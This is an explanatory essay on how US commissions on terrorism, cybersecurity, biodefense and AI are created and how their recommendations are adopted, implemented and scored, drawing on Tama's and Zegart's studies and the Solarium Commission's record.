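# How expert commissions on terrorism, cyber, biodefense and AI have shaped policy

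## What a commission is and how its advice becomes policy

When the US government faces a hard technical or security problem, it often appoints a temporary panel of prominent people to study it and recommend what to do. Most of these panels are called commissions, though some are called task forces, study groups or advisory boards. There is no standard definition, but the most useful one comes from *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, in which the political scientist Jordan Tama counts a panel as a commission only if it is temporary and has at least two members, one or more of whom must be private citizens. Under his definition, Congress or the executive branch must create the panel, and it has only informal advisory power and must produce a final report within four years.

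The requirement that a commission include a private citizen excludes inquiries by sitting legislators alone, such as Congress's own first investigation of the September 11 attacks. The limit to advice excludes the base-closing commissions, which had real leverage because the president and Congress had to accept or reject their lists of military bases without revision. Congress and the executive branch have no duty to follow through on an ordinary commission's report, as *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research group, points out.

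Congress alone created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), although that total includes some that only plan anniversaries and memorials. Tama divides policy commissions into crisis commissions, which follow a disaster or scandal, and agenda commissions, which follow no such event and whose sponsors want to advance work on an issue.

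Cynics think officials appoint commissions to protect themselves, so that they can get credit for acting without taking a position and blame the panel if its advice proves unpopular. Optimists hope that respected outsiders from both parties can break a deadlock by agreeing on something elected officials could not safely propose themselves, as many observers think Alan Greenspan's panel on Social Security did in 1983. The same commission can do both. President George W. Bush set up the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004 mainly to relieve pressure over the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but its report still led him to reorganize parts of the FBI and the Justice Department.

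### Three ways to create one

Congress can create a commission by passing a law that sets its subject, the number of members, who appoints them, its deadlines and its powers. Deadlines for the final report have ranged from under six months to three years or more. Straus (2022) warns in *Designing Congressional Commissions* that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can take six months before any work starts.

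A statute usually also tells federal agencies to give the commission the information it asks for. *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin 2022) found that such clauses typically come with no means of enforcement, so a commission may have no recourse when an agency ignores it. A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, is the obvious remedy, but Congress has given that power to only 12 commissions since 1989, including the 9/11 Commission and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The power seems to work best as a threat. The 9/11 Commission issued three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and the City of New York, and settled all three disputes without going to court. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission waited until requests and public pressure had failed, and according to a study by Michael Perino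 that Straus and Wolanin cite, the delay let financial firms stall until the commission ran out of time. As a milder measure, Congress required its commission on wartime contracting to notify the relevant committees whenever it could not get testimony or documents.

The second way to create a commission is through an executive order by the president or a directive from a department head. This is quicker. Bush signed the order for the Robb-Silberman Commission nine days after the chief weapons inspector told Congress that the Iraqi stockpiles probably did not exist. But only a statute can grant subpoena power, so a commission created this way depends on the president to make agencies cooperate. The president's support can be more useful than a subpoena. Bush told agency heads to report their plans for each Robb-Silberman proposal to a White House adviser, who then met with them often to push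 for the proposals they resisted. That pressure ends if the president loses interest or leaves office.

Panels that advise the executive branch usually fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972 out of concern that advisory groups had multiplied and worked out of sight. The act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) lists the main duties: a panel must have a membership fairly balanced in its points of view, announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, open them to the public unless an exemption applies, keep detailed minutes and let the public inspect its records. Members can still draft papers and gather facts in private, because the open-meeting rule does not cover preparatory work.

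FACA also requires the president to tell Congress either what he proposes to do about a presidential panel's public recommendations or why he will take no action. For commissions that Congress creates, the founding statute often determines whether FACA applies. For example, Congress exempted the Graham-Talent Commission on weapons of mass destruction but wrote some similar requirements into its statute.

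The third way is for a think tank, a foundation or a group of former officials to convene a panel and pay for it. Tama's definition excludes these private panels because no public body created them, but they hold hearings, publish recommendations and lobby for them much as official commissions do, and people in Washington call them commissions too. They have no power to compel cooperation, so agencies need not give them documents and officials need not reply to them. But they choose their own members and deadlines, and FACA does not apply to them as long as the executive branch does not manage or control their work.

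The nine panels in the table include examples of all three origins. Each panel is listed under the date of its final report, except the biodefense panel, which continued after its first major report and is listed under that report's date.

| Commission | Sponsor | Reported | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremer (National Commission on Terrorism) | Congress | June 2000 | International terrorism |
| Hart-Rudman (US Commission on National Security/21st Century) | Secretary of Defense | February 2001 | National security strategy and organization |
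| 9/11 (National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States) | Congress | July 2004 | The September 11 attacks |
| Graham-Talent (Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism) | Congress | December 2008 | Nuclear and biological terrorism |
| Biodefense (Blue Ribbon Study Panel, later Bipartisan Commission, on Biodefense) | Private | October 2015 | Biological threats |
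| Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity | President | December 2016 | Cybersecurity |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | Congress | March 2020 | Strategy against major cyberattacks |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Congress | March 2021 | AI and national security |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Congress | April 2025 | Biotechnology and national security |

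### From report to practice

Publication is an early step in turning a commission's advice into policy. A recommendation is *adopted* when someone writes it into a law, an executive order or an agency decision, and *implemented* when someone carries it out with the money, staff and authority it needs. The Solarium Commission's call for a National Cyber Director illustrates the difference well because it went through every stage.

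In its March 2020 report, the commission recommended that the White House have a Senate-confirmed cyber director. *National Cyber Director Act* (Langevin 2020), a House floor speech, traces the idea to a private panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Langevin, a Rhode Island congressman who sat on the commission, had co-chaired that panel and then spent nine years trying to pass a bill. Successive presidents had meanwhile chosen to keep a cyber coordinator in the White House, until John Bolton, as President Trump's national security adviser, abolished the job. Langevin thinks the abolition improved the bill's chances in 2020, because nobody had seriously expected it.

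A proposal can be dropped before the commission publishes it. When the Solarium commissioners could not agree on an item, they weighed whether keeping it was worth a dissent that critics could exploit. After publication, the most common danger is neglect. A proposal then needs someone in office to take it up and push it through, as Langevin did for this one.

Langevin put the recommendation into a bill, H.R. 7331. A general idea gains or loses force in drafting, because the text must specify whom the director answers to and what the director may see and coordinate. Carolyn Maloney, a committee chairwoman, cosponsored the bill and held a hearing on it. The House Rules Committee then let Langevin's side offer the whole text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

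The NDAA is the annual defense policy law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills Congress takes up each year, so legislators add measures that would struggle to get a vote alone. It has included a ban on government use of Huawei equipment, and the version for fiscal year 2021 had about 1,300 provisions. The bill gives a commission a chance each year to get its proposals enacted, but the House and Senate pass separate versions and then negotiate a common one in conference, where provisions can be weakened or dropped. The commission's leaders told the Senate Armed Services Committee that both chambers' bills contained language on a cyber director, while some of their other proposals were in only one bill. Even so, Langevin credits Senator Angus King, the commission's co-chair, with getting the Senate to accept a strong version of the cyber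 director language, so a weaker outcome was evidently possible.

**Authorization.** The proposal stayed in the act as section 1752, which the Cyberspace Solarium Commission matched to its recommendation 1.3. President Trump vetoed the whole bill over other matters, and the recommendation was adopted when Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. An executive order would have been faster for many proposals because it needs no conference or vote, but a later president can revoke it with a signature. The coordinator's job that Bolton abolished had no basis in statute.

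**Appropriation.** US spending takes two steps. An authorization permits a program and may name a sum for it, but nobody can spend that money until Congress provides it in an appropriation. The NDAA is an authorization, so the cyber director's office existed in law on January 1, 2021, but had no money to run. The Senate confirmed Chris Inglis, a former Solarium commissioner, as the first director that June. He had about $250,000 of White House contingency money, enough for three or four hires, according to MeriTalk's *Inglis Sees NCD Office Growing to Around 75 People*. On November 3 he told a House committee that the lack of a budget was still holding the office back, as reported in MeriTalk's *Inglis NCD Office Should Have 25 Employees by End of December*. Congress provided $21 million later that month in an infrastructure law.

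The gap of more than ten months did limited harm here because Congress closed it, which it does not always do. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered senior Pentagon officials to form a steering committee on advanced AI but gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee's busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later.

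**Agency action.** Implementation begins once an office has the money to hire staff and start using its powers. Implementation often takes further legislation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists two more laws that affected the new office within about a year. One let it borrow staff from other agencies, and the other required the director to work with them. Agencies that dislike a change can slow it at this stage without defying anyone, by delegating it, studying it or assigning it too few people.

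**Later review.** Panels tend to disband long before anyone can fully carry out their advice, as noted in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book. Some therefore leave behind a private or non-profit group that keeps lobbying for the recommendations and tracking their progress. The Solarium Commission's is CSC 2.0, at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which publishes a yearly assessment of each recommendation. Its scores need careful reading, because FDD can call a provision implemented when it has only been adopted. It describes the 22 Solarium provisions in the 2021 NDAA as implemented nine months after the report, when the cyber director's office, one of the most important of them, had no director, staff or appropriation.

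Reversals also show up in review. Because the office was created by statute, only Congress can abolish it, and no adviser can eliminate it as Bolton eliminated the coordinator's post. The president still decides who runs the office and how much influence that person has. On November 20, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the director, Sean Cairncross, was leaving and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would act in his place. Three days later the plan had changed, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, was to run the office temporarily, in addition to his intelligence and AI duties, while Davies sought Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

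## How to measure a commission's influence

For most of 2021 the National Cyber Director's office existed in law but had almost no money. Someone scoring the recommendation to create the office that July could have defended calling it a success or a failure. Scholars who score dozens of commissions face this choice repeatedly, and their totals depend heavily on how they make it.

Thomas Wolanin made the earliest systematic count in 1975, tracing the government's response to 99 commissions. According to Tama, he found that Congress or the executive branch had acted on an important recommendation from about half of them. That test is easy to pass, because a commission can meet it with one important recommendation even if the government doesn't act on forty others.

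### Adoption counts and insiders' ratings

Tama built a data set of all 51 national security commissions that reported between the start of the Reagan administration in 1981 and the end of 2006. He scored each in two ways, which the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson describes in the roundtable by Holsti and colleagues. The adoption score records whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. For the rating, Tama interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and government officials and asked them to grade a commission's impact on policy from 1 (no impact) to 5 (very large impact). The median rating was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on assigning women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

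Other people can repeat an adoption count, but a diluted proposal counts the same as an intact one. The 9/11 Commission wanted a powerful director of national intelligence. Congress created the post but withheld meaningful authority over budgets and personnel, and the proposal still counts as adopted.

The two-year limit also makes a commission's score depend partly on luck. Early in 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that terrorists would probably attack Americans on their own soil, and the press and the new administration largely ignored it. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, The Wilson Quarterly, 2011) describes how, after September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's co-chairs to testify and wrote a bill based on their main proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. That was just within the limit. If the attacks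 had come a year later, the same report would probably have scored as a failure. The Iraq Study Group was less lucky. President Bush rejected its principal proposals in 2006, but Barack Obama's campaign took its Iraq plan from the group's report, and he began carrying it out as president in 2009, after the limit had passed.

Ratings can capture influence that doesn't show up in a statute. Former Reagan officials told Tama that a 1983 commission on the Beirut barracks bombing hastened the American withdrawal from Lebanon by strengthening the position of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who opposed the intervention, in arguments inside the administration. But ratings depend on memory, often many years later, and some raters had served on the commission they were rating.

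Tama deposited an extended version of the data in a public archive as *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), where readers can examine the scores. The listed response rate is 79 percent.

### Counting only what agencies carried out

*Spying Blind* (2007), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, applies a harder test. To find out whether US intelligence agencies had adapted to terrorism before September 11, 2001, Zegart collected twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from the preceding decade and traced what happened to their recommendations. She could score 514 of these, of which 340 concerned intelligence.

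| Outcome of the 340 intelligence recommendations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partially implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Even the count of 35 successes overstates what the agencies did. The book describes several of the 35 as minor proposals to keep studying a problem. In a blog post from the same year, *9/11: Hindsight Bias?* (2007), Zegart wrote that most of them were.

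She relied on the judgment of people who had worked on the original studies or in the affected agencies, because she expected any errors they made to overstate progress. She used at least two sources for each recommendation and recorded the more favorable answer when they disagreed. This rule worked against her argument that the agencies had failed to change, so the 10 percent is more of an upper limit than a best guess. She dropped 25 recommendations because she could not establish what had happened to them after talking to three key sources.

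The figure is a better measure of agencies than of commissions, though. Only six of the twelve studies came from blue-ribbon commissions. The rest came from think-tank task forces and the government's own reviews, including a House committee staff study with 74 intelligence recommendations and an FBI strategic plan with 54. The six commissions supplied 97 of the 340 recommendations, so their rate could be well above or below 10 percent. The government also had about five years before the attacks to act on the studies published in 1996, but only months to act on Hart-Rudman. And because Zegart gave every recommendation the same weight, a request for further study counted as much as a plan to reorganize the CIA.

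Tama finds that commissions often matter, while Zegart finds that almost nothing came of the ones she studied, but their results conflict less than they seem to. In his response to the roundtable, Tama attributes the difference partly to Zegart's stricter standard and partly to her choice of decade, since the 1990s had no crisis large enough to force changes on the intelligence agencies. He also counted only principal recommendations, which a commission's members are likely to push hardest, while Zegart counted all recommendations.

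### The argument over the ratings

The reviewers in the roundtable admired Tama's book but questioned how reliable his scores were. Johnson had worked for Les Aspin on the Aspin-Brown Commission, a 1995–96 review of the intelligence agencies, and he thought its rating of 2.78 was too low. He credited it with less visible changes, such as the disclosure of the total spy budget and better dialogue between intelligence officers and the officials they serve. The Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although by Tama's own account the government adopted none of its principal recommendations over the next year and a half. Johnson also pointed out that each score rests on two to twenty interviews, with a median of six, and he thought even six too few to give much confidence.

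Tama replied that the ratings were the right tool for detecting quiet influence, because officials would surely consider behind-the-scenes changes when they graded a commission. That is a fair defense of the method in general, but it does not help much here, because those same ratings put Aspin-Brown below Bremer. Either the raters overlooked the changes Johnson has in mind or they thought less of them than he does. Johnson is well informed but not neutral. Tama did not address the small number of interviews.

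If the raters answered in whole numbers and Tama took a simple average, at least nine people must have rated Aspin-Brown, since no smaller group can produce an average of 2.78, and at least twelve must have rated Bremer. These two scores are therefore probably more reliable than Johnson feared, but the difference between them is still too small to mean anything. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about a point, chance alone will often produce a gap of 0.4 between two groups of that size, and the actual gap is 0.3. The 9/11 Commission's lead of 1.66 points over the median is much harder to attribute to chance. The ratings can separate the most influential commissions from ordinary ones, but they cannot rank the ordinary ones against each other.

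Another reviewer, Glenn Hastedt, wanted researchers to track what happens to recommendations after they are adopted. He accepted that a commission is not responsible for what agencies do after it disbands, but thought a full evaluation had to cover those actions. His example was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which grew out of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations and which he described in 2012 as virtually invisible under two presidents. He suggested sorting adopted recommendations into changes to budget, personnel and organization, and expected the organizational changes to face the most problems.

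Erik Dahl, the third reviewer, thought Tama's standard for success was rather low but did not fault him for it. His example was the panel that investigated the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa. Tama counts it as a success because it led to more money for embassy security, yet neither the bombings nor the panel changed how Americans saw the terrorist threat before September 11.

Tama defended counting adopted proposals, whether or not they were implemented, on the grounds that commissions can only advise, so persuading policymakers to adopt a proposal is already remarkable, and that implementation mostly happens after a commission has disbanded. This seems right for judging how well the commissioners did their job. Someone deciding whether to set up a commission needs separate counts of adopted and implemented proposals. The average commission in Tama's study cost only $3 million, but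 a commission also takes a year or two, during which people may put off other action, and a law that no agency carries out does little to justify that.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Even a complete record of which recommendations were carried out can overstate a commission's influence, because officials might have done the same things without it. Tama concedes that other experts or policymakers had already proposed most of what commissions recommend. For example, the idea of a director of national intelligence goes back at least to a 1971 report, according to Hastedt. Lee Hamilton, later the 9/11 Commission's vice chair, had also publicly endorsed the idea before the commission began work.

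Statistics do little to show whether a commission caused a policy change. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the chapter of Tama's book that analyzes the 51 cases, compares commissions with one another. This can show which kinds of commission see more change, but not what would have happened without a commission. Tama therefore used case studies to test the skeptics' view that commissions rarely cause policy change.

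Tama's most convincing example is the Robb-Silberman Commission, which in 2005 proposed combining the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism work in one service, and putting several parts of the Justice Department under a new assistant attorney general for national security. Tama looked at what officials had been planning before the report and found that the White House had not considered changes on that scale. He also looked at who opposed the changes, and found that the FBI's director was against the first and Justice Department officials were split on the second. Then he asked people inside the agencies why both had gone through within a year. A Justice Department official told him the changes "wouldn't have happened but for the commission," and a senior FBI official agreed, while acknowledging that the bureau had resisted.

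The FBI official's agreement is stronger evidence than similar statements from commissioners, because people who fought a change have little reason to flatter the panel that forced it on them. The evidence for Hart-Rudman's influence is weaker. A congressional aide told Tama that the Department of Homeland Security would not exist without the commission. That may be true, but it is one person's guess about a period when Congress was under enormous pressure to act. It is easier to believe that the commission shaped the department than that it caused the reorganization, since it had a detailed plan ready when legislators went looking for one.

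A commission can also deserve credit for getting an old idea enacted. The idea of a cyber director predated the Solarium Commission, but the commission might deserve credit for the 2020 vote to create the job. John Bolton's abolition of the cyber coordinator's post may also have contributed to that vote.

### Scoring the Solarium Commission

The Solarium Commission is a good case to practice on, because its successor body has published a status for each of its 82 original recommendations every year since 2021. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, uses five categories:

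| Status | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Implemented | A law that includes the recommendation, an executive order, or "other definitive action" |
| Nearing or partial implementation | A bill or order with a clear path to approval, or partial implementation in law or policy |
| On track | Consideration for a bill, order or other policy, or measurable signs of progress |
| Progress limited or delayed | No rejection, but no bill and no known policy action either |
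| Significant barriers | No movement expected soon, though a future crisis could revive it |

The top category requires only adoption. The next one combines recommendations that Congress has enacted in part with recommendations that have not been adopted but are in a promising bill, which may still fail.

Ma reports percentages, from which the number of recommendations follows:

| Year | Implemented | Nearing or partial | Both together |
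|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 (22.0%) | 11 (13.4%) | 29 (35.4%) |
| 2022 | 25 (30.5%) | 23 (28.0%) | 48 (58.5%) |
| 2023 | 33 (40.2%) | 23 (28.0%) | 56 (68.3%) |
| 2024 | 39 (47.6%) | 26 (31.7%) | 65 (79.3%) |
| 2025 | 29 (35.4%) | 28 (34.1%) | 57 (69.5%) |

Adding the second category raises the score by at least 13 percentage points in every year and by more than 30 in each of the last two. The commission's score for its first year with that category included is the same as its score for its fifth year without it, 35.4 percent.

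The number of implemented recommendations fell by ten in 2025, just over a quarter of the previous year's total, which is odd given the written definitions. Cutting an office's budget does not repeal the law that created it, so a recommendation should rarely lose a status it earned through legislation. Ma attributes the reversal largely to cuts, turnover and missing leadership, which suggests that recommendations are scored on adoption when they rise and on money and staff when they fall. That probably makes the 2025 figure more realistic than the earlier ones, but it also makes the series less consistent.

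The commission's supporters have tended to count recommendations nearing implementation as implemented. FDD's *Solarium Turns Five* (March 2025) stated that Congress and the executive branch had implemented 80 percent of the 82 recommendations. In the most recent scores, 47.6 percent were implemented, and the total comes close to 80 percent only if those "nearing" implementation are included. In October 2025, the same month as Ma's report, FDD's memo on the commission's lessons put the share implemented at three-quarters.

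Ma's own report has a similar slip. Its text describes more than three-quarters of the commission's 116 recommendations, including those from later white papers, as fully implemented or nearing implementation. The chart beside that sentence shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, a total of 79, or 68 percent. More than three-quarters would be at least 88. *Solarium Turns Five* used the same phrase in March, so the sentence may be left over from before the scores fell.

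The comparison with other commissions matters more because FDD uses it to argue that Solarium did unusually well and that future commissions should copy it. FDD's memo compares the 58 percent of Solarium's recommendations that the government "implemented or partially implemented" within two years with an average of about 31 percent "fully adopted" for commissions not prompted by a crisis. If the 31 percent covers only full adoption, the comparable Solarium figure is the 30.5 percent from 2022, which is almost exactly average.

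Tama's figure may include partial adoptions, since Johnson describes Tama as counting recommendations adopted "wholly or at least in part." If so, Solarium's score should include them too, which would put it between 30.5 and 58.5 percent. It would be 58.5 percent only if all 23 recommendations in the middle category had been partly adopted and none were merely waiting in a bill. Checking each of the 23 would establish the exact score.

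Another mismatch would remain even then, because Tama counted only principal recommendations, while the Solarium percentages cover all 82, many of them subsidiary. The commission's first group, on government organization, has five main recommendations and six supporting ones. Small proposals may be easier to pass than big ones, or easier to forget, so it is hard to guess which way this biases the comparison. On this evidence, Solarium did at least about as well in its first two years as a typical commission of its kind, and perhaps a good deal better. Its later rise to 47.6 percent is impressive but can't be compared with Tama's scores, which cover only two years.

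None of these percentages measures whether the commission caused a policy, because the top status requires only a law, an order or some other action. For example, one Solarium recommendation asked for an updated national cyber strategy. The Biden administration issued one in March 2023, but a new administration might well have done so without the recommendation. Ma acknowledges in general terms that some government policy reflects the commission's work only "indirectly through alignment" with its framework.

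### A procedure for scoring a commission

Someone with a few weeks and access to a handful of officials could score a commission as follows.

1. List every recommendation before looking up what happened to it. Mark the principal ones, normally those in the executive summary, and score them separately as well as with the rest.
2. Choose the dates in advance. A score at two years allows a comparison with Tama's data, and another at five years catches late adoptions and reversals.
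3. Record each recommendation as adopted in full, adopted in part or not adopted, and name the law, order or agency decision that adopted it. Count a pending bill as not adopted, however good its prospects.
4. Score implementation separately by checking for money, staff and authority.
5. Use at least two informed sources for each judgment, including one with no tie to the commission. Where they disagree, take the answer that hurts the scorer's own argument. Zegart was arguing that reform had failed, so she took the higher score, and a commission's former staff should take the lower one.
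6. For each principal recommendation that the government adopted, find out whether officials were already planning the change, who opposed it, and what those opponents now think made the difference. Treat the commission's influence as well established only if the change was not already coming and someone outside the commission gives it the credit.
7. Publish the counts with their total, and keep the categories apart. For Solarium in 2022 that would read: 25 of 82 adopted, 23 partly adopted or pending, 34 neither.

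## Choosing the moment: before or after a crisis

Members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence received a memo in January 2019, as the commission was starting work, on how earlier commissions had fared. The memo, *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff, 2019), drew on records of all 55 national security commissions that Congress or the executive branch set up between 1981 and 2009. Its figures use the same two-year limit as the adoption scores in Tama's book.

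| Key recommendations | Crisis commissions | Agenda commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 56% | 31% |
| Partly adopted | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

A commission with ten key proposals could therefore expect the government to adopt five or six in full if the commission followed a disaster or scandal, and about three if it did not. Tama and Kirchhoff told the AI commissioners, whose commission had not followed a crisis, to expect some action on about half of their recommendations.

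The table also shows that FDD's 31 percent average counts only full adoptions. Solarium's score on the same measure was 30.5 percent, which is average. When partial adoptions are included, the average rises to 48 percent and Solarium's score to at most 58.5 percent. Solarium may still be an exception, but by about ten points rather than the 27 that FDD's figures imply.

Commissions probably don't explain the whole gap between the two columns, since officials would make some changes after an attack anyway. Crisis panels also often investigate a single failure and propose fixes for it, which officials may accept more readily than a new policy.

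Tama's book nevertheless calls a crisis the most important condition for a commission's influence. The memo is more encouraging and attributes the outcome "at least as much" to the commission's own work. The book is probably the better guide, because the memo's readers were about to run an agenda commission.

### Why a crisis helps

In ordinary times, interest groups and officials protecting their turf can block most changes in Washington, and a major bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. A disaster makes existing arrangements unpopular, so leaving them alone becomes risky. Officials then have to act, but they often don't know or agree on what to do, as Tama explains in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*.

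A commission's proposal can break this kind of deadlock by becoming a focal point, an option that rivals settle on because each expects the others to accept it. When a senator offers a plan, the other party will suspect the motives behind it. A plan that respected Democrats and Republicans have signed raises less suspicion, and an official who supports it can cite the panel to defend that choice. Tama thinks this political credibility usually matters more than the members' technical expertise.

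His figures on dissent fit the theory. According to Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*, about two-thirds of commissions issue unanimous reports, and the government adopts about half of the most important recommendations in those reports, compared with a third for divided commissions. Some of that difference probably comes from the subject, because questions that commissioners can agree on are likely to be easier for Congress too.

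A unanimous report achieves little without pressure to act. The Moynihan Commission, which Congress created in 1994 to study excessive government secrecy, issued a unanimous report with a model bill in 1997. Three major newspapers covered it favorably. A survey of six congressional commissions, which Andy Wright introduced on the legal site Just Security in 2021, found no sign that the report affected policy. Lee Hamilton introduced a bill based on the report, but it died in committee.

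A commission formed after a crisis can also report too late to shape the response. Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to find out what had caused the crash, and the panel reported in 2011. By then Congress had passed its main response, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, working from a template by the Treasury secretary. The commission might have had little effect even if it had reported earlier, because it had no mandate to make recommendations and its members split along party lines.

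### Why executive and narrow panels do better

Tama found that commissions also have more influence, on average, if the executive branch creates them or if their mandate is narrow.

The executive branch's main advantage in creating commissions is speed, because Congress has to pass a law and then wait for several party leaders to appoint members. The independent investigation of the 2012 attack on the US mission in Benghazi, Libya, took three months, while the 9/11 Commission took about a year and a half. Members chosen by one administration also tend to be less polarized, which helps them agree while officials are still under pressure. Even so, Congress created 29 of the 45 national security panels formed between 1993 and 2011, by Tama's count in The Wilson Quarterly. Centrist legislators frustrated with Congress initiated many of them.

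A narrow mandate reduces the number of people who have to agree, both on the panel and afterwards. In 2000, Congress had a commission review one agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. No comparable crisis had prompted the review, but later directors of the agency adopted many of its recommendations. They could make many of these changes themselves, whereas the Moynihan Commission's plan would have changed how the whole government handles secrets.

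These advantages come with a drawback that adoption rates don't measure. A president who sets a panel's question can leave out the embarrassing part. For example, Bush's order for the Robb-Silberman Commission did not cover how his White House had used the intelligence on Iraq. A panel that looks only at one agency's mistakes may also miss causes outside that agency. These panels may therefore have high adoption rates partly because nobody asked them the hardest questions.

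The averages also have large exceptions. The 9/11 Commission was congressional and had a broad mandate, yet it received the highest rating in Tama's study.

### Two commissions after the same attack

In August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Two commissions followed, which Tama compares in his book. The first, under the retired admiral William Crowe, examined embassy security for the State Department. It reported in January 1999, five months after the bombings, and led to major security upgrades.

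The second was the Bremer Commission, which Congress created to review all the country's laws, policies and practices against terrorism. The statute allowed three months to choose the ten members, one more for them to start meeting and six for the work, so the report should have been out in 1999. But the commission began only about six months before it reported in June 2000, 22 months after the bombings. Bremer arguably began as a crisis commission, but like an agenda commission, it reported when few officials felt any urgency.

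*Countering the Changing Threat of International Terrorism* (2000), the report of the National Commission on Terrorism, may not have created much urgency either. It described American policies as "basically on the right track" but found serious problems in how agencies carried them out. Most of its several dozen recommendations were about particular rules and procedures. The commission wanted the CIA to exempt terrorist informants from its restrictions on recruiting informants with criminal pasts. It also wanted a computer system to track foreign students, sanctions on Afghanistan, and plans for the Pentagon to take charge after a catastrophic attack if necessary.

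Civil liberties and Arab-American groups sharply criticized several of these ideas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Commission on Terrorism Report* (2001). Senators Jon Kyl and Dianne Feinstein put some of the recommendations into a bill, which passed the Senate in 2000 but got no further.

Some of the report's proposals became law after September 11. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 to expand counterterrorism powers, required the government to fully implement the student tracking system. That was less than seventeen months after the report, which seems to conflict with Tama's finding that the government adopted none of the principal recommendations within a year and a half. He may not have counted student tracking as a principal recommendation, or he may have stopped counting at the attacks. Either way, the pressure on Congress had changed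 since June 2000, while the arguments for the system were much the same.

Tama's theory predicts the contrast between the Crowe and Bremer panels, but the contrast doesn't establish which part of the theory is right. The Crowe panel was faster, narrower and closer to the officials who had to act. It also had an easier subject, since safer embassies draw far fewer objections than looser surveillance rules.

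### Hart-Rudman and the Department of Homeland Security

The Hart-Rudman Commission made its case much more forcefully but also had no effect at first. It released its final report on January 31, 2001, eleven days after George W. Bush took office. On the first page of the executive summary, quoted in Tama's *Reforming Homeland Security and Intelligence after 9/11* (2011), the commission warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. It said the government had "no coherent or integrated governmental structures" to deal with one and proposed a new National Homeland Security Agency.

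Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing, and the *New York Times* published no article on the report. The timing probably hurt, because William Cohen, the defense secretary who had sponsored the commission, had just left office with President Clinton, and the new administration had no stake in his project. Mac Thornberry, a Texas congressman, introduced a bill for the agency that March, but it made no progress before the attacks.

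The commission wanted to build the agency around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters, and add the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2004) notes that these three were to remain distinct entities within it.

Senator Joseph Lieberman championed the proposal only after September 11. Replying to reviewers in the roundtable by Holsti and colleagues, Tama writes that Lieberman had not been keenly interested before then, although the report had been available for eight months. After the attacks, Lieberman could take up a finished plan from a bipartisan panel that had predicted them.

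Bush at first resisted creating a homeland security department. In October 2001 he set up a coordinating office in the White House under Tom Ridge, the former governor of Pennsylvania, and for months his administration argued that this was enough. But in June 2002 he proposed a department larger than the one the commission had described. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act that November.

The new department had about 22 organizations and 180,000 employees. It included the four agencies on the commission's list, but also the Secret Service, the rest of the immigration service, and the Transportation Security Administration, which had not existed when the commission reported. The commission had wanted the border agencies to stay distinct. The department kept the Coast Guard intact, but in 2003 it split up the Customs Service and put its inspectors in the same bureau as the Border Patrol.

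Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, thinks the commission had put the idea "on the shelf" before anyone wanted it. He cites research on other disasters that found reform most often follows when proposals are already in circulation. The department's history fits this finding well. It also shows how little control a commission has over a proposal that others revive later. Hart-Rudman supplied the central idea and the first list of agencies, but the White House and Congress decided how far to take the proposal.

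### Reporting to the next president

The Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity also reported around a change of president, this time deliberately. President Obama created it by executive order in February 2016 and set its deadline for December 1, after the election but before his successor took office. Its twelve members, led by his former national security adviser Tom Donilon, produced 16 recommendations and 53 detailed action items, many with deadlines in the new administration's first months. With only seven weeks left in office, Obama asked the commission to brief Donald Trump's transition team.

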